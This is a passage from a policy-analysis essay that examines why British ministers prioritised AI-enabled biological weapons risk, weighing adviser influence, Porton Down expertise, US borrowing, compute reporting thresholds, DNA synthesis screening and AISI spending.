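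#### Which explanation fits all of them?

The influence of advisers and think tanks explains this pattern best, because the disasters they feared most included both engineered pandemics and uncontrolled AI. A nerve agent can kill many people, but it does not spread from person to person. This influence explains the attention to cyberattacks less well, since GCHQ had its own reasons to worry about them.

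A simpler explanation is that ministers chose biology because it was one of the most serious dangers, and the advisers just noticed early. The nuclear case gives this some support, because ministers seem to have considered what AI could change as well as what it could destroy. But the two explanations are compatible, since without measurements ministers had to rely on somebody's judgement that the danger was serious, and the advisers were well placed to give it.

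### Words, tests and law

Under each of the four explanations, we would expect some testing. Clifford told the committee that nine leading AI companies had agreed at Bletchley to work with governments to test their next models for the most extreme risks. The explanations differ more on law, but there is little on record there for any AI danger.

In the July 2024 King's Speech, which sets out the government's plans for new laws, Labour promised legislation to place requirements on developers of the most powerful AI models. About 20 months later, Computer Weekly's *The upcoming King’s Speech* criticised the lack of a bill or consultation. The May 2026 speech had no AI bill either, according to Mondaq's *King's Speech 2026* (2026).

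Burnham's arrival brought no change at first. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* described Labour backbencher Alex Sobel's proposal to prohibit superintelligent AI as the most significant, but bills from individual MPs rarely become law. When ministers announced measures in October 2026, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute told ITPro, in *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, that they contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers". She added that a duty to report incidents might apply only to operators of essential services, which would be the victims of those incidents.

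In July 2025 *Beyond the Binary* reported that Britain had no targeted framework for openly released AI models and that an AI bill was expected that year. The gap matters for biological misuse because these models are the hardest to make safe. But Parliament has passed no general law on any of the dangers from frontier AI, so the lack of one does not show that ministers took biological weapons less seriously than the other dangers.

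#### The American executive order

President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 is an example of a stronger rule. It required developers to report to the federal government on any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as genomes, the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower. Specialised models can become useful with far less computing than a general chatbot, so the higher threshold would have missed many of them.

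CSIS noted that the order was broad and had few specifics, with biosecurity one of the exceptions. Britain had no equivalent rule, although its researchers had distinguished biological models from language models that summer. On this point the US, with its larger biodefence establishment, took stronger action, as the large-bureaucracy version of the readiness thesis would predict.

The rule lasted less than fifteen months, until President Trump rescinded the order on the day he returned to office in January 2025. America's agencies and budgets could not prevent this, because a new president can cancel an earlier president's order. After that, both countries relied mainly on companies agreeing to have their models tested. The Straits Times' *Britain plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* reported that an order Trump issued in June 2026 asked companies to give the government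 access to their models voluntarily.

#### DNA screening

The two countries' positions on screening synthetic DNA orders are also close. British ministers were considering new legislation in August 2026, people familiar with the matter told The Straits Times. One option was to amend existing laws to make screening compulsory, with a duty to report worrying orders to the authorities. Ministers were also considering whether to intervene in partnerships between AI companies and academic institutions with large collections of genome data, which would extend their involvement beyond chatbots to the training of biological models.

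The US government has a new screening policy, but it covers only scientists with federal grants. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American security organisation, argues that Congress could extend the policy to everyone else and already has a text for doing so. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) gives two reasons for optimism: both parties see screening as a matter of national security, and industry supports putting the requirements into law. Hopkins wants enforceable rules and may therefore overstate their prospects, but acknowledges that Congress could deadlock.

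American interest in screening continued after the health agencies lost staff and the presidency changed hands, so it must have had support beyond those agencies.

#### Where the money went

The biology spending fits the follow-through version of the thesis well. The Cabinet Office described the National AI Biosecurity Initiative as bringing together UKHSA, the Animal and Plant Health Agency and Dstl with the new AI Biosecurity Lab and the life sciences industry. The lab's first tasks, detecting outbreaks and developing treatments, are close to what the public health agencies already do.

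Spending on AI safety in general fits that explanation less well. Most of it went to AISI, which did not exist when the priority began, and some of AISI's most detailed published work is on loss of control. British ministers were willing to pay for work on a danger that no existing agency was ready to handle.

### How much came from the United States

If Britain had simply copied American warnings, its own institutions would explain much less of its decision. Several facts suggest some borrowing. The American companies OpenAI and Anthropic were publicly discussing biological misuse before Sunak did. Three of the four early studies that Peppin and colleagues reviewed involved the same American contractor, Gryphon Scientific, which the British government hired in January 2024. Britain's testers therefore began with some of the same specialists as the companies whose models they would test.

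Dependence on America also limits what Britain can do with the expertise it has. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reported in October 2026 that AISI had resumed testing frontier models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, after the Trump administration had blocked access for testing bodies outside the United States. While the block lasted, scientists at Porton Down could not have told ministers what information the newest American models would provide about anthrax, however much they knew about it themselves.

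In *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety*, the human rights lawyer Mando Rachovitsa argues, as Meyer did, that Britain changed course in 2025 to align with American priorities. She adds that both governments proposed renaming the international network of institutes, but the other members rejected the proposal.

It is hard to say which government was following the other, because Britain renamed its institute in February 2025, about four months before the United States did. Rachovitsa also notes that Britain helped lead two rounds of joint testing that the Americans did not take part in. Her argument is stronger on bias, which both governments dropped. They had nothing to align on biological weapons, because both were concerned about them before and after the change.

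Other evidence suggests that Britain acted on its own initiative. The March 2023 white paper mentioned biosecurity before OpenAI or Anthropic had any known agreement with the taskforce, and Britain announced its institute before the US did. Britain also chose not to copy the most specific American rule, the lower threshold for biological models.

The UK and US more likely drew on a common source than copied each other. The same companies briefed both governments, and researchers moved between British think tanks, American universities and AI companies. Both governments acted within weeks of each other in the autumn of 2023, before anyone had published a controlled study of uplift. That timing is easier to explain if they had listened to the same people than if their biodefence establishments had reached the same conclusion independently.

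This also weakens the American case as evidence for the readiness thesis. The United States had large biodefence agencies and made AI-enabled biological weapons a priority, but that does not show that the agencies led it to do so.

### The three versions of the readiness thesis

The large-bureaucracy version does not explain why the subject became prominent. Britain raised it at least as early as the United States and gave it a central place at an international summit, while spending much less on defence against biological weapons. The version better explains the depth of policy, since the United States wrote the more specific rule and Britain bought American expertise when it needed to test models. A large establishment may help a government act in detail, but Britain did not need one to make the subject a priority.

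The comparison with other dangers weakens the small-core explanation more than Dstl's late appearance does. Loss of control became a headline risk without a core of specialists, so a core is not necessary. Nuclear weapons had an excellent core but hardly featured, so a core is not sufficient either. The evidence still supports a weaker claim, that a group of trusted experts makes a priority easier to sustain. Dstl's role grew under Labour, and the government's interest in testing chemistry and biology has been unusually steady.

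Public evidence supports the follow-through version best, though only for part of the spending. Ministers put new money for biology into detection, vaccines and existing laboratories, and new money for cyber security into work alongside the National Cyber Security Centre. AISI is a large exception. Because the government was willing to create an institution, readiness was a result of the priority as well as a cause of what followed. By the time Labour took office, AISI had staff, tests and agreements with companies, so dropping biological weapons as a priority would have meant dismantling existing work.

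Counting AISI as a ready institution could save the whole thesis. The thesis would then explain why priorities last, which is useful, but no longer which risks a government takes up in the first place.

### The limits of one case, and the records that would decide

The four explanations overlap. Clifford was both an adviser and part of Downing Street's operation, and AISI was founded by a prime minister, has advisers from the think tanks and gets help from Porton Down. Because Britain is a single case with many possible causes and one main outcome, several combinations of causes fit equally well. Comparing five dangers helps, but they are not independent cases, because the same few people made decisions about all of them.

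Secrecy also distorts the record. Think tanks publish their recommendations and tell their funders when ministers adopt them, while weapons scientists and intelligence officers mostly do neither. The advisers' explanation may look strongest partly because advisers leave the most evidence, and the Porton Down explanation may look weakest because its evidence is classified. Both judgements should therefore be cautious.

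Comparing other countries could test these explanations better than studying Britain alone. Rachovitsa counted seven more AI safety institutes, including those in Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Canada, France and India. All appeared after the same warnings and most after the same summit, but their countries' biodefence differs a great deal. If the institutes in countries with strong biological laboratories test for biological misuse and the others do not, that would support the readiness thesis. If they all test for it, the warnings probably mattered more than the laboratories.

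Downing Street's papers from May to October 2023 might show who first put biological weapons at the top of the agenda, and whether anyone objected. They should include briefings for Sunak's meeting with the company heads, and drafts of the summit's aims and the Royal Society speech. An early note from the Cabinet Office's biosecurity officials would revive the readiness thesis, while a memo from an adviser or a company would weaken it further.

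The taskforce's minutes would show whether its advisory board, which included three national security officials, discussed biology before September. Dstl's records should show which department first paid it to work on language models, and when. If that first payment came before September, the conclusion about Porton Down would change.

Most of these papers will not become public soon. Government files normally go to the National Archives after 20 years, so those from 2023 are due around 2043, and officials can withhold anything that affects national security. Freedom of information requests face similar exemptions. Interviews would be quicker. Clifford, Hogarth, Dowden and Ollie Ilott, who moved from Sunak's private office to run the taskforce, were all close to the decisions, as was whoever drafted the page of aims in September 2023. But people tend to overstate their own role, so their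 accounts would be most useful where two rivals agreed or a dated document supported one of them.
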